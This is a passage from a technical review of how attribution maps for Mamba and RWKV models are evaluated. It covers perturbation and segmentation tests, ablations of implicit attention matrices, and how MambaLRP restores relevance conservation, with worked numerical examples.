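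A fixed map that highlights the centre of every image would be a harder baseline to beat. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so this map might have a gap well above zero even though it contains no information about the model. Until someone measures this baseline, it is unclear how much of a gap of 40, or of 23, comes from identifying what the classifier used.

The tables also leave out simple gradient methods. All the maps tested on ViM-S start from an implicit attention matrix, so the scores show which of these maps is best, but not whether the matrix is needed. Chefer and colleagues included alternatives in their table for ViT-base. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's features by their gradients, had a gap of 7.5. An earlier form of relevance propagation had a gap of 1.6, barely above that expected from a random ranking. Those two results are weak evidence about newer methods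 or about Mamba. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later supplied the missing comparisons for Mamba.

Ali and colleagues report no error bars, although sampling error is unlikely to threaten the main result. With 50,000 photographs, the standard error of a single accuracy is at most about 0.2 percentage points. An improvement of 17 points is far outside that range, but the difference between 23.1 for rollout and 23.0 for Mamba-Attribution is negligible. Sampling error reflects only the choice of photographs, and all the ViM-S results come from one set of published weights. A second model trained in the same way from a different random start might give different gaps.

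The Mamba results are also limited to maps for the class the model predicted. Chefer and colleagues tested maps for both the predicted and the correct class, and the gap of Transformer-Attribution was 37.1 for the predicted class and 39.0 for the correct one. ViM-S misclassifies almost one intact photograph in five, and in those cases the map explains a mistake. If masking hides what misled the model, its answer may become correct. Accuracy under positive perturbation then rises, which lowers the map's score even though the map found the right region.

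## Perturbation tests on text, and the evidence for RWKV

Perturbation tests on text replace words with a token that stands for an unknown word, much as tests on images black out pixels. This leaves the sentence's length and the positions of the remaining words unchanged. Ali et al. and Zimerman et al. both use two such tests, activation and pruning, which they took from work on transformers.

### Activation and pruning

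The activation test starts from a sentence of only unknown-word tokens and restores the original words in steps, beginning with those the map ranks as most relevant. The probability the model gives to the correct class is plotted at each step. A good map makes this probability rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Pruning starts from the intact sentence and replaces the least relevant words first. The measure is the squared difference between the model's logits for the intact and pruned sentences. With a good map, the important words are replaced last, so the logits should change little for most of the test, and a smaller area under the curve of this difference is better. A table caption in the preprint by Zimerman and colleagues reverses both directions, contradicting the arrow and bold type in the same table.

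Take an invented review, "a dull and lifeless film", and a map that ranks its words in the order dull, lifeless, film, a, and. Suppose that a classifier responds as follows:

| Words present | Probability of "negative" | Logit for "negative" | Squared change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.0 | 10.24 |
| dull | 0.80 | 1.4 | 3.24 |
| dull, lifeless | 0.94 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| dull, lifeless, film | 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.09 |
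| a, dull, lifeless, film | 0.96 | 3.2 | 0.00 |
| all five | 0.96 | 3.2 | 0.00 |

Activation restores the words going down the table, and the area under the probabilities is 0.876. Pruning removes them going back up, and the area under the squared changes is 1.722. Restoring the words in the opposite order would produce a much lower activation score, because the probability would stay near 0.5 until "lifeless" was restored.

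The activation and pruning tests show the classifier the same six sentences whenever a map has no negative scores, and Mamba-Attribution produces none. Negative scores matter because pruning sorts words by absolute relevance, so a strongly negative word would come at different points in the two tests. The two tests therefore measure the same experiment in two ways, and agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between independent tests would be.

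Both also measure only whether the top-ranked words are enough for the prediction. Neither removes the most relevant words first, as positive perturbation does on images, although Ali and colleagues label their two columns "Positive" and "Negative". If a long review condemns a film in six places, a map that ranks one of them near the top and the other five near the bottom can still score well.

The two measurements differ when masking makes the model more confident. If removing filler raises the logit of the correct class from 3.2 to 5.2, the probability of that class goes up and the activation score improves. In the pruning test, the same change gives a squared error of 4, as it would if the logit had fallen to 1.2. Doubling a model's logits also quadruples its pruning score, even if the map stays the same.

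*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that a map predict the effects of an intervention and that training have prepared the model for the altered inputs. For masking, the model must have seen masked contexts during training. Language models trained on ordinary text have probably seen few sentences made up mostly of unknown-word tokens, which is the kind of input the activation test starts with. By this definition, a high activation score would not be enough to call such a model's map faithful.

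### Film reviews

Ali and colleagues first ran the two tests on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. They compared Mamba-Attribution on a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Transformer-Attribution on BERT, a widely used transformer for text. Both models had been fine-tuned on the reviews and were about equally accurate. They mention BERT-large when describing the experiment, but the model they link to is the smaller BERT-base.

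Ali and colleagues reported the results as curves, without giving the areas under them. They judged Mamba's maps comparable to the transformer's and occasionally better. They plotted the two models in separate graphs because the models differ in the scale of their logits and in how they react to random changes in the text. Each graph includes a curve for a random ranking, the baseline missing from the image tables.

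Ali and colleagues also published reviews with the words coloured by weight. In one negative review, Mamba-Attribution gave the most weight to the reviewer's rating of "1". Its maps generally highlighted fewer words than the transformer's, which Ali and colleagues consider an advantage. Sparse maps are easier to read, but a model may have used many words a little, and a sparse map would misrepresent that, so the perturbation curves are better evidence than the coloured reviews.

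Zimerman and colleagues repeated both tests with the same Mamba model, and the full-layer matrix gave better areas than the S6-only matrix on each. These results are also available only as curves.

### ARC-Easy without fine-tuning

Numerical results are available for larger models. Both teams tested language models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, without fine-tuning them for the task. The Pythia models in the table are transformers trained on the same text collection as the Mamba models.

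| Model | Map | Activation (higher is better) | Pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.3B | Mamba-Attribution, S6-only | 0.915 | 1.765 |
| Mamba 1.3B | Mamba-Attribution, full-layer | 0.934 | 1.588 |
| Mamba 2.8B | Mamba-Attribution, S6-only | 0.918 | 1.239 |
| Mamba 2.8B | Mamba-Attribution, full-layer | 0.939 | 1.082 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Transformer-Attribution | 0.909 | 1.832 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer-Attribution | 0.920 | 1.255 |
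| Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-Attribution | 0.872 | 2.456 |
| Mamba-2 790M | Mamba-Attribution | 0.885 | 2.103 |

Replacing the S6-only matrix with the full-layer one improves all four Mamba scores. The activation score rises by about 2% in both models, and the pruning score, where lower is better, falls by 10% in the smaller model and 13% in the larger. The table has no error bars, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary with a different sample of questions.

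The pruning score can also change more with the model than with the matrix. With the S6-only matrix, it falls by 30% from the smaller Mamba to the larger one, and it falls by 31% between Pythia models similar in size to the two Mambas. The activation score hardly changes in either family. Two unrelated methods are unlikely to have both become a third better at ranking words, so the larger models' logits probably just shift less when words are removed.

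For this reason, the small differences between Mamba and Pythia mean little, and Ali and colleagues include Pythia only for context. The lower scores of the two Mamba-2 models, which Ali and colleagues attribute to the models' size, also mean little. The table has no other map for Mamba-2 to compare with theirs, and no original Mamba of 130M or 790M. The results show that the method runs on Mamba-2, but not how good its maps are. Zimerman and colleagues did not test their full-layer matrix for Mamba-2.

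The activation scores are probably not plain averages of the probability of the correct answer. Gu and Dao found that Mamba models of about these sizes answer 65.5% and 69.7% of intact ARC-Easy questions correctly. When a model prefers a wrong option, the right one can have a probability of at most 0.5, so the smaller model's average over all intact questions cannexceed 0.655 + 0.345 × 0.5 = 0.83. The published area is 0.915, even though it also covers questions with most of their words missing. This could be because the teams used only questions the model gets right, tracked the probability of the model's own answer instead of the correct one, or divided by the probability for the intact question. Neither team states which it did, and anyone adding a new method to the table would need to know.

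### What the recipe contributes

Ali and colleagues also changed parts of the recipe on Mamba 1.3B, keeping the S6-only matrix:

| Variant | Activation (higher is better) | Pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.915 | 1.765 |
| "Mean head aggregation" | 0.881 | 2.102 |
| Maximum over channels | 0.842 | 1.899 |
| Minimum over channels | 0.761 | 2.344 |
| Negative values kept | 0.756 | 2.421 |

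The second row is puzzling because the default method already averages over the channels. A likely explanation comes from the image experiments, where a row with the same name has exactly the same scores as attention rollout. If the label means the same thing here, the row compares Mamba-Attribution with plain rollout, and the gap between them comes from the gradient term and the removal of negative values.

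On that reading, these two steps improve both scores by nearly twice as much as the full-layer matrix does on the same model. On images, by contrast, the matrix accounted for most of the improvement, and these steps did not widen the perturbation gap of the S6-only maps. One possible reason is that an ImageNet photograph usually has one main subject, so a map that does not depend on the class will often highlight the right region anyway. In a science question, the words that point to one answer may differ from those that point to another, and only the gradient can separate them.

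Keeping negative values gives the worst result on both tests. Rollout multiplies matrices across layers, and the product of two negative entries is positive, so evidence against an answer in two successive layers can become evidence for it. Removing negative values prevents this. The image ablation supported this choice on the basis of plausibility, and this result adds support from a test aimed at faithfulness.

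Both teams also used the maps to improve prompts. AMPLIFY takes explanations from a small stand-in model, here a Mamba with 790 million parameters, and adds them to the examples in a prompt. Zimerman and colleagues tried it on two Mamba models and three reasoning tasks. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points with S6-only maps and by 6.1 with full-layer maps. Most of the difference came from Snarks, a sarcasm-recognition task. The words a map highlights can help a model answer even if the stand-in model didn't rely on them, so this experiment measures how useful the maps are but gives little evidence about their faithfulness.

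### The RWKV experiment

Ali and colleagues named RWKV as future work in the first version of their paper, and Zimerman and colleagues extended the method to it. Their quantitative evidence for RWKV is one experiment. They appended a [CLS] token to every IMDB review and fine-tuned the last layers of a 430-million-parameter model to classify the reviews. They then ran the activation and pruning tests with maps built from the RWKV matrix and plotted the curves beside those for Mamba and BERT. They describe the three sets of results as comparable, but, as with ViM-S and DeiT-S, similar scores on different models do not show that the maps are equally good.

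A more informative comparison is between two maps of the same RWKV model, one built with the gate and one without. Including the gate gave consistently better curves. Since RWKV's gate is always positive, it affects the ranking within a layer only by changing how much each channel counts in the average. The improvement suggests that channels with a nearly closed gate at [CLS] were adding noise to the map, as expected if the gate blocks their output from the rest of the network.

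Zimerman and colleagues also published pictures of RWKV's matrices, which show distinct horizontal tiles where Mamba's look more continuous. A word with a large key should produce a vertical streak, since every later position gives it a large weight until that weight decays. The gate produces horizontal structure because it scales whole rows. The pictures fit the finding that the gate matters, and suggest that differences between rows can hide the differences between words that a map should show.

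In the main text, Zimerman and colleagues conclude from the RWKV results that their formulation can yield state-of-the-art attribution "for an entire family of models". The experiment does not support this for RWKV, because it includes no competing method. Gradient times input and relevance propagation could both have been tested, and either might have beaten the implicit attention map. Without published areas, readers also cannot tell how much the gate helps.

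The ablation does not test the token shift, and the map omits this shift for the values. The shift is RWKV's closest equivalent to Mamba's convolution, and removing the convolution degraded Mamba's image maps more than removing the activation or the gate did.

The evidence also covers only one model and one task with two classes. There are no RWKV results on ARC-Easy, where the Mamba models needed no fine-tuning, or on images, although image versions of RWKV exist and Zimerman and colleagues plan to include them. Their survey of earlier work mentions RWKV-6, but they tested an older model. A footnote links to a file named "rwkv-2-pile-430m", which indicates the second version of the architecture.

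### Newer versions of RWKV

Later work on RWKV has mostly addressed other questions. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried tools for steering the outputs of Mamba and RWKV and for reading predictions from their intermediate layers. These tools deal with the contents of the hidden state and do not score the input words.

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026), a study of programming assistants, comes closest to a new test. Jacopin asked why models handle tests written inside a function's documentation better than tests in a separate block. He reconstructed attention weights for RWKV-6 by unrolling its state, much as Ali and colleagues had done for Mamba, and also examined six transformers. In five of the seven models, the markers of inline tests received 2.8 to 4.4 times stronger attention. He then intervened in RWKV-6's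 state to knock out the connection and to strengthen it, and reports that the results support a causal role.

Such an intervention leaves the text intact, so it avoids unfamiliar unknown-word tokens. But it tests one kind of connection chosen in advance. A map has to rank every token in a particular input, and Jacopin's experiment does not measure how well the reconstructed weights do that.

Another approach doesn't use attention matrices, so it doesn't need one derived for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines relevance propagation rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers. Across 15 architectures, including Mamba, these rules covered 99.92% of the operations in the models' computation graphs. This coverage means the method can produce maps for these models, but the paper tests faithfulness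 only on image models and text transformers, so how good the maps are for Mamba remains open.

RWKV-7 needs a new derivation, because it forgets in a different way. In the version Zimerman and colleagues analysed, each channel multiplies its memory by a fixed factor at every step. *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025) gives the newer rule for a group of channels called a head:

S_t = S_{t−1} G_t + v_tᵀ k_t, where G_t = diag(w_t) − k_tᵀ (a_t ⊗ k_t)

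The state S is now a table in which each token stores its value v under its key k. The vector w_t sets the general decay, and the term after the minus sign removes part of what earlier tokens stored under similar keys. The vector a_t controls how much is removed. Unrolling this rule gives each earlier token i the weight k_i G_{i+1} … G_t r_tᵀ, where r_t is the receptance. This is still one number for each pair of tokens, so there is an implicit attention matrix for each head, instead of one for each channel. Its entries can be negative and its rows have no fixed sum. In both respects it is more like Mamba's matrix than the older RWKV's.

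Suppose token 1 has the key (1, 0), token 2 the key (0, 1) and token 3 the key (1, 0) again, with every entry of w and a equal to 1. At the third step, G_3 erases everything stored under the first key and leaves the second alone. In the older RWKV, a token could not single out one earlier token for deletion. With a receptance of (1, 1), token 1 then has a weight of 0 and token 2 a weight of 1. The map would correctly show that token 1 no longer contributes but, as in Mamba, would not show that token 3 removed it.

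Masking tests on RWKV-7 would also need to handle the start of the text carefully. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that omitting a special marker at the beginning of the input makes some RWKV-7 models significantly worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The effect was strongest in small models and weaker in a transformer used for comparison. The paper suggests that the model has trouble retaining the first token it reads. If a test included this marker in the ranking, a map's score could depend on where it placed a token that carries no information about the text. Removing the marker might instead make the first real word hard to retain. A map that ranked this word low would then be right for the altered input but possibly wrong for the model in normal use.

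## Segmentation tests: does the map cover the object?

Both Mamba papers also compare their maps with an outline of the object in the photograph. The classifier learned only from labels for whole images, such as "African elephant", without being shown where the elephant is. Ali and colleagues nevertheless expect a good explanation method to produce a reasonable outline of the foreground. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, a 2021 user study, describes such tests as based on the assumption that a map for a label should overlap the region a person has marked for that label. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, this makes the comparisons tests of plausibility. The results still matter for faithfulness, because Ali and colleagues used them to choose between versions of their method and because they sometimes contradict the masking results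 for the same model.

### From a map to a score

The photographs come from ImageNet-Segmentation, a subset of ImageNet with 4,276 images from 445 categories. Each image has a hand-drawn mask that assigns every pixel to the object or the background. The test follows the protocol of Chefer and colleagues, which enlarges the map to the size of the image and counts every pixel above the enlarged map's mean value as part of the object.

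Take an invented picture of 100 pixels in which the object covers 30. The map marks 40 pixels, and 24 of them lie on the object. Three measures compare the map with the mask:

- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the map and the mask agree. They agree on 24 object pixels and on 54 of the 70 background pixels, so the accuracy is 78%.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels that both assign to a class by the number that at least one of them does. For the object this is 24/46, or 0.52, and for the background 54/76, or 0.71. The mean of the two, mIoU, is about 0.62.
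- Average precision needs no threshold. It ranks the pixels by score and, at each object pixel, notes what share of the pixels so far belong to the object. If five pixels come in the order object, object, background, object, background, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, with an average of 0.92. The mean over all photographs is the mean average precision, or mAP.

A useless map can have high pixel accuracy. In the invented picture, a map that marks nothing has an accuracy of 70% but an mIoU of only 35%. A map that marks half the pixels at random has an expected accuracy of 50% and an mIoU between about 25% and 33%, depending on the size of the object. The early form of relevance propagation that Chefer and colleagues tried on ViT-base had an accuracy of 51.09% and an mIoU of 32.89%. These scores are close to those of random marking, which is consistent with the method's tiny perturbation gap.

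A fixed patch in the middle of the frame is a harder baseline here too. In a centred photograph, it could easily cover 24 of the 30 object pixels and score the same 0.62 as the map in the example, though it contains no information about the classifier. Neither Mamba paper reports such a baseline.

The threshold can matter as much as the map. If another map of the same picture gives each object pixel a score of 0.5 and each background pixel 0.1, the mean is 0.22, and using it as the threshold marks exactly the pixels in the mask. If five of the object pixels are then raised to 8, the mean rises to 0.595, the other object pixels fall below it, and mIoU drops from 1 to 0.45. The average precision is still 1 because every object pixel still ranks above every background pixel.

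Thresholds differ between papers. A replication study, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), keeps the mean as its threshold, but *LeGrad* (2024), which presents an explanation method for vision transformers, uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the same 4,276 photographs. Its mIoU of 58.7% is therefore not directly comparable with the scores below, even though one of them is almost identical.

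### The scores

Zimerman and colleagues report results for both matrices on ViM-S, alongside DeiT-S. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model and matrix | Map | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM-S, S6-only | Raw attention | 67.64 | 74.88 | 45.09 |
| ViM-S, S6-only | Rollout | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
| ViM-S, S6-only | Mamba-Attribution | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 |
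| ViM-S, full-layer | Raw attention | 67.66 | 80.00 | 47.28 |
| ViM-S, full-layer | Rollout | 76.40 | 83.90 | 58.48 |
| ViM-S, full-layer | Mamba-Attribution | 79.60 | 86.40 | 62.51 |
| DeiT-S | Raw attention | 59.69 | 77.25 | 36.94 |
| DeiT-S | Rollout | 66.84 | 80.34 | 47.85 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer-Attribution | 79.26 | 84.85 | 60.63 |

The full-layer matrix improves mIoU with all three recipes, by 2.2 points for raw attention, 7.0 for rollout and 8.3 for Mamba-Attribution. Mamba-Attribution with the full-layer matrix gives the best map for ViM-S, as it did in the masking tests. This agreement is some evidence for this map, since the two tests have different weaknesses.

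Further down the ranking, the segmentation and masking tests disagree about which of two maps of the same classifier is better. Mamba-Attribution with the S6-only matrix has an mIoU 7 points higher than raw attention with the full-layer matrix (54.24 against 47.28), but in the masking test, where a larger gap is better, its perturbation gap is 11 points smaller (23.0 against 34.4).

Part of the disagreement comes from the threshold, which masking does not use. Replacing the S6-only matrix with the full-layer one in raw attention leaves pixel accuracy almost unchanged but raises mAP by 5.1 points, so the ranking of the pixels improved much more than the outline did. Even by mAP, S6-only Mamba-Attribution scores slightly higher than full-layer raw attention (81.70 against 80.00).

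The threshold also affects the comparison with DeiT-S. With raw attention, DeiT-S scores 8 points lower in mIoU than ViM-S with the S6-only matrix, but higher in mAP. Its map ranks the pixels better, although the mean is a poor threshold for separating the object from the background.

With Mamba-Attribution, ViM-S leads DeiT-S by 1.9 points in mIoU when the full-layer matrix is used, but trails it by 6.4 points with the S6-only matrix. Ali and colleagues warned against ranking models by such scores, and their warning applies here as well. Rollout has an mIoU of 55.42 on ViT-base, the larger transformer that Chefer and colleagues tested, 7.6 points higher than on DeiT-S.

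### What each part of the layer contributes

Zimerman and colleagues then left parts of the layer out of the matrix, one at a time, without changing the classifier. In the row without the gate, for example, the model still uses its gate, but the map leaves it out.

| Matrix | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 79.60 | 86.40 | 62.51 |
| Without the activation | 79.32 | 86.22 | 62.41 |
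| Without the gate | 75.11 | 80.12 | 55.78 |
| Without the convolution | 70.01 | 78.87 | 50.64 |
| S6 only | 72.39 | 80.09 | 53.19 |

Leaving out the activation lowers the score by a tenth of a point, far less than the one-point discrepancy between the S6-only row and the figure Ali and colleagues published.

The gate and the convolution matter far more, and their effects depend on each other. Removing the convolution lowers mIoU by 11.9 points, but removing the convolution, the gate and the activation together lowers it by only 9.3. If the parts contributed independently, removing all three would lower it by 18.7 points, the sum of the separate losses. Adding the gate and the activation to S6 alone lowers mIoU by 2.6 points, whereas adding the gate once the convolution is present raises it by 6.7.

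Smoothing by the convolution may explain this. The gate gives some channels much more weight than others, which may leave holes in the averaged map, and the convolution may then fill them. Objects are mostly connected regions, so a smoother map would tend to match their masks better, whether or not the classifier used the patches in the holes. Blurring the S6-only map by a similar amount would show how much of the gain comes from smoothness alone, but Zimerman and colleagues do not report this control.

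The table also suggests that overlap is not a good measure of how well the matrix describes the layer. The matrix without the convolution describes more of the layer's computation than the S6-only matrix, because it includes the gate and the activation as well as the recurrence, but its maps cover the object less well. Zimerman and colleagues conclude that the convolution and the gate are crucial for a reliable representation. The ablation supports that conclusion for object coverage, but a better reason to include both is that they appear in the layer's equations.

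### Design choices made with this score

Ali and colleagues used the same photographs to decide how to combine the channels in rollout, with the S6-only matrix:

| Way of combining channels | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
| Maximum | 69.96 | 79.41 | 48.73 |
| Minimum | 63.02 | 66.31 | 34.71 |
| Product | 74.04 | 74.16 | 50.46 |
| Mean, lowest 20% of weights discarded | 70.23 | 80.55 | 50.86 |
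| Mean, lowest 40% discarded | 69.59 | 80.57 | 50.45 |
| Mean, lowest 60% discarded | 70.17 | 79.22 | 50.66 |
| Mean, lowest 80% discarded | 70.23 | 78.96 | 48.95 |

The mean has the highest mIoU and mAP, but the product has the highest pixel accuracy, by three points. Only the minimum is clearly bad, with an mIoU close to that of random marking. Discarding four fifths of the weights lowers the score by only 2.6 points, which suggests that a small share of large weights determines most of the outline. Ali and colleagues say the mean performs on par with the alternatives, which is fair given such small differences.

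The choice to set negative values to zero in Mamba-Attribution has a larger effect:

| Treatment of negative values | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 |
| Kept | 68.15 | 80.95 | 48.71 |
| Replaced by absolute values | 69.82 | 81.12 | 48.16 |

Setting negative values to zero raises mIoU by 5.5 points compared with keeping them, but raises mAP by less than one point. The ranking of the pixels is therefore about equally good either way, and most of the benefit seems to come from where the mean falls as the threshold for dividing the map. A masking test depends only on the ranking, so it might show almost no benefit on images. Ali and colleagues do not report a masking test on images for this choice, although removing negative values did give better results in their test on science questions.

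Choosing a design on the same 4,276 photographs used for its published score usually inflates that score somewhat, though the effect is probably small here because there were so few options and so many photographs. A bigger concern is that this procedure would have penalized any version that faithfully highlighted background the classifier used.

### Maps as training labels

Segmentation scores also have a practical use. Drawing masks by hand is slow, so researchers often train segmentation models on approximate masks, known as pseudo-labels, which they make from the maps of a classifier trained on image labels. The standard maps for this purpose are class activation maps (CAMs), which combine a late layer's features according to how strongly the classifier links them to a class.

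Zimerman and colleagues tested Mamba-Attribution in this role on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. They fine-tuned ViM-S and DeiT-S under the same conditions and compared the resulting pseudo-labels with the correct masks. The mIoU, now averaged over all the classes and the background, was 52.11% for Mamba-Attribution on ViM-S and 35.99% for a CAM on DeiT-S. ToCo, a more elaborate method that adds training objectives to improve the CAM, reached 61.10% on DeiT-S.

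The 16-point lead over the plain CAM could come from the model or the method, because both differ. Testing a CAM on ViM-S or Transformer-Attribution on DeiT-S would separate the two effects. The ImageNet results suggest that the method accounts for much of the lead, since Transformer-Attribution on DeiT-S came within two points of Mamba-Attribution there.

Neither method was better on every class. Mamba-Attribution scored 77% on aeroplanes and 71% on birds, compared with 18% and 14% for the plain CAM, but on dogs it scored 21% and the CAM scored 55%. On the background, the CAM scored only 49%, compared with 82% for Mamba-Attribution. The CAM may have marked large areas of sky as aeroplane or bird, in which case a different threshold could have narrowed the gap. The experiment evaluates only the pseudo-labels and does not train a segmentation model on them.

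Overlap with the object is the right measure when the map is used to produce segmentation masks. Someone who needs masks of sheep wants the sheep marked even if the classifier recognised them by the grass.

### When a faithful map should miss the object

An explanation of the classifier has to show the grass. Suppose that the invented picture has a ten-pixel watermark in one corner, outside the object, and that the classifier relies only on it. A map that marks exactly the watermark is then completely faithful, but its pixel accuracy is 60% and its mIoU is 0.30, lower than the score for marking nothing. A map that marks exactly the object gets a perfect score, although it is completely wrong about the classifier. If the classifier uses both the object and the watermark, the faithful map marks both and has an mIoU of 0.80, which is still lower than the score for a map of the object alone.

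The Chinese watermark that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found may be a real example of a classifier using something outside the object. The classifier was ViM-S, as in the segmentation tests. Some maps, including S6-only rollout and Mamba-Attribution, failed to show the whole watermark, and a segmentation test would have given them higher scores for this. However, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues infer the watermark's influence from their own map. Erasing the watermark and running the classifier again would test that influence directly.

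Their other examples show how easily people return to plausibility when they judge maps by eye. They praise their map of a wild boar for staying on the boar and ignoring other objects, and they describe the attention-based maps of a paint brush and a flagpole as unfaithful. These judgements may be correct, but looking at the map cannot establish that. *MambaLIFT* (2026) presents a newer method for VMamba, another image model built on Mamba, and describes its maps as generally more focused on the target than those of MambaLRP. In a photograph of a pineapple, it finds less relevance in the surrounding scene, which is an improvement only if VMamba did not use the scene.

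Even when the classifier relies entirely on the object, a map that correctly marks what it used can score poorly. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a map should contain the whole object or only the few places that decide the label. They point out that complete objects impress people more and are more useful for later tasks. But if the classifier recognises an elephant by its tusks alone, a map marking only the five tusk pixels gets an mIoU of 0.45, well below the 0.62 of the first invented map, which marked 16 pixels of background.

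Other researchers have drawn the same general conclusion. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) notes that an explanation method can raise its localisation score by favouring the foreground regardless of what the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a map can have a perfect IoU and still be unfaithful.

An experiment on brain scans illustrates the difference. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained classifiers to recognise three types of tumour, with and without an extra objective that keeps the maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With this objective, the share of scans in which the map's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map's total relevance inside the tumour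 rose from 11% to 18%. The masking tests did not show a matching improvement, as one result got better, one got worse and the third stayed the same.

This experiment covers one dataset, one type of map and one random seed. It also compares two different classifiers, so the masking scores may partly reflect how each reacts to damaged images. The comparison of maps on ViM-S avoids this problem because it uses the same classifier throughout. Earlier work had shown that parts of these scans outside the tumour also reveal its type, so a map that covers more of the tumour could leave out some of the evidence the classifier used.

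Some localisation tests try to reduce this uncertainty by making the surroundings less informative. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) discusses one such test, the grid pointing game, which joins confidently classified images of different classes into a grid and measures the share of positive relevance for a class that falls on that class's image. With four images, a uniform map would score a quarter. The other images should contain little evidence for the class, but they can still influence the output, so relevance on them is not necessarily an error.

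In most ImageNet photographs, the classifier probably does base its answer on the object, so an mIoU near that of random marking, averaged over thousands of photographs, is a good reason to distrust a method. The segmentation test is less useful for choosing between maps that already cover most of the object, because a few extra points may come from smoothing, from the threshold or from filling in parts the classifier ignored.

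The test would be a stronger check if it used only photographs where the object is known to drive the prediction. Researchers could find these photographs by using the masks in ImageNet-Segmentation to check that the classifier keeps its prediction when the background is blacked out and changes it when the object is blacked out. Blacking out pixels has side effects, but this restriction would remove many of the cases in which a faithful map should miss the object. Neither Mamba paper reports scores for such a subset.

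## Comparison with gradient-times-input and relevance propagation

The image tests did not show whether a good map of a Mamba model needs an implicit attention matrix. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared S6-only maps of ViM-S with several methods that use gradients to work backwards from the class score, including their own MambaLRP. Plain gradients did no better than a random ranking, and MambaLRP did best. MambaLRP does not build the attention matrix explicitly, but a short derivation shows that it uses the same matrix implicitly. The benchmark therefore largely compares ways of turning that matrix into a map.

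### Gradient times input

The gradient of a class score with respect to an input value is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the input value to get the value's attribution. For the score f = 3a + 2b with a = 1 and b = 4, the gradients are 3 and 2, and the attributions are 3 and 8, which sum to the score, 11. Adding up the attributions of all the channels or pixels in a word or patch gives a single attribution for that word or patch.

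This agreement between the parts and the total is called conservation. It holds for any linear function without a constant term but usually fails for curved functions. For f = a² and a = 3, the score is 9 and the gradient is 6, so the attribution is 6 × 3 = 18.

A map can still be useful when its attributions sum to the wrong total. Doubling every attribution, for example, would leave the ranking of the patches unchanged, and masking tests depend only on the ranking. The map is distorted when a network inflates the attribution along some routes but not others, because the inflated routes then dominate it.

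Two common variants are meant to make gradients more reliable. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real input, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. For f = a² and a baseline of 0, the average gradient on the way to 3 is 3, so the attribution is 9, which equals f(3) − f(0). Its attributions always add up to the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline, apart from a small error from using a finite number of steps.

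### Where Mamba breaks conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the class score as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the network. Under its basic rule, LRP-0, each layer divides relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If an output of 5 is the sum of 2 and 3 and has a relevance of 10, the inputs get 4 and 6. In a linear layer without biases, this gives the same result as gradient times input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore started from gradient times input and found three parts of a Mamba block where the total relevance changes on the way back.

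The first is the SiLU activation, x × sigmoid(x). At x = 2, its output is 1.76 and its gradient is 1.09, so the attributed total is 2 × 1.09 = 2.18. At x = −2, the output is −0.24 but the attributed total is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The error equals x² times the slope of the sigmoid at x, times the gradient from later layers.

Gradient times input has a problem in the S6 recurrence because A, B and C depend on the input. In an invented example, token 1 has left a channel with a state of 3. Token 2 adds nothing to the state, but its value of 1 sets the step size, so the state shrinks to 3 × exp(−1) = 1.10, which is also the output. Gradient times input gives token 1 a relevance of 1.10. It gives token 2 a relevance of −1.10, because a slightly larger token 2 would have shrunk the state further. The relevances therefore sum to zero, although the output is 1.10.

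Gradient times input doubles the total relevance at each gate. For example, if the recurrence supplies 4 and the second branch 0.5, their product is 2, and each branch receives a relevance of 2, for a total of 4. After ten blocks, relevance that went through every gate has grown by a factor of 1,024, while relevance that took the skip connection around every block is unchanged.

Normalisation layers also break conservation, a problem that work on transformers had already addressed. These layers divide a vector by its own size, so doubling the vector does not change the output. The gradient along the vector is therefore zero, and the layer's gradient-times-input scores sum to practically zero.

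### The repairs

MambaLRP corrects each failure by treating some quantity as constant during the backward pass. The forward computation stays the same, so the model's prediction doesn't change.

- For SiLU, it treats sigmoid(x) as a constant. At x = 2 the gradient becomes 0.88 and the total 1.76.
- For S6, it treats A, B and C as constants at every step, so the layer behaves like an ordinary linear recurrence.
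- For the gate, it treats half of the product as a constant. Each branch then gets half of the relevance, which is 1 and 1 in the example above.

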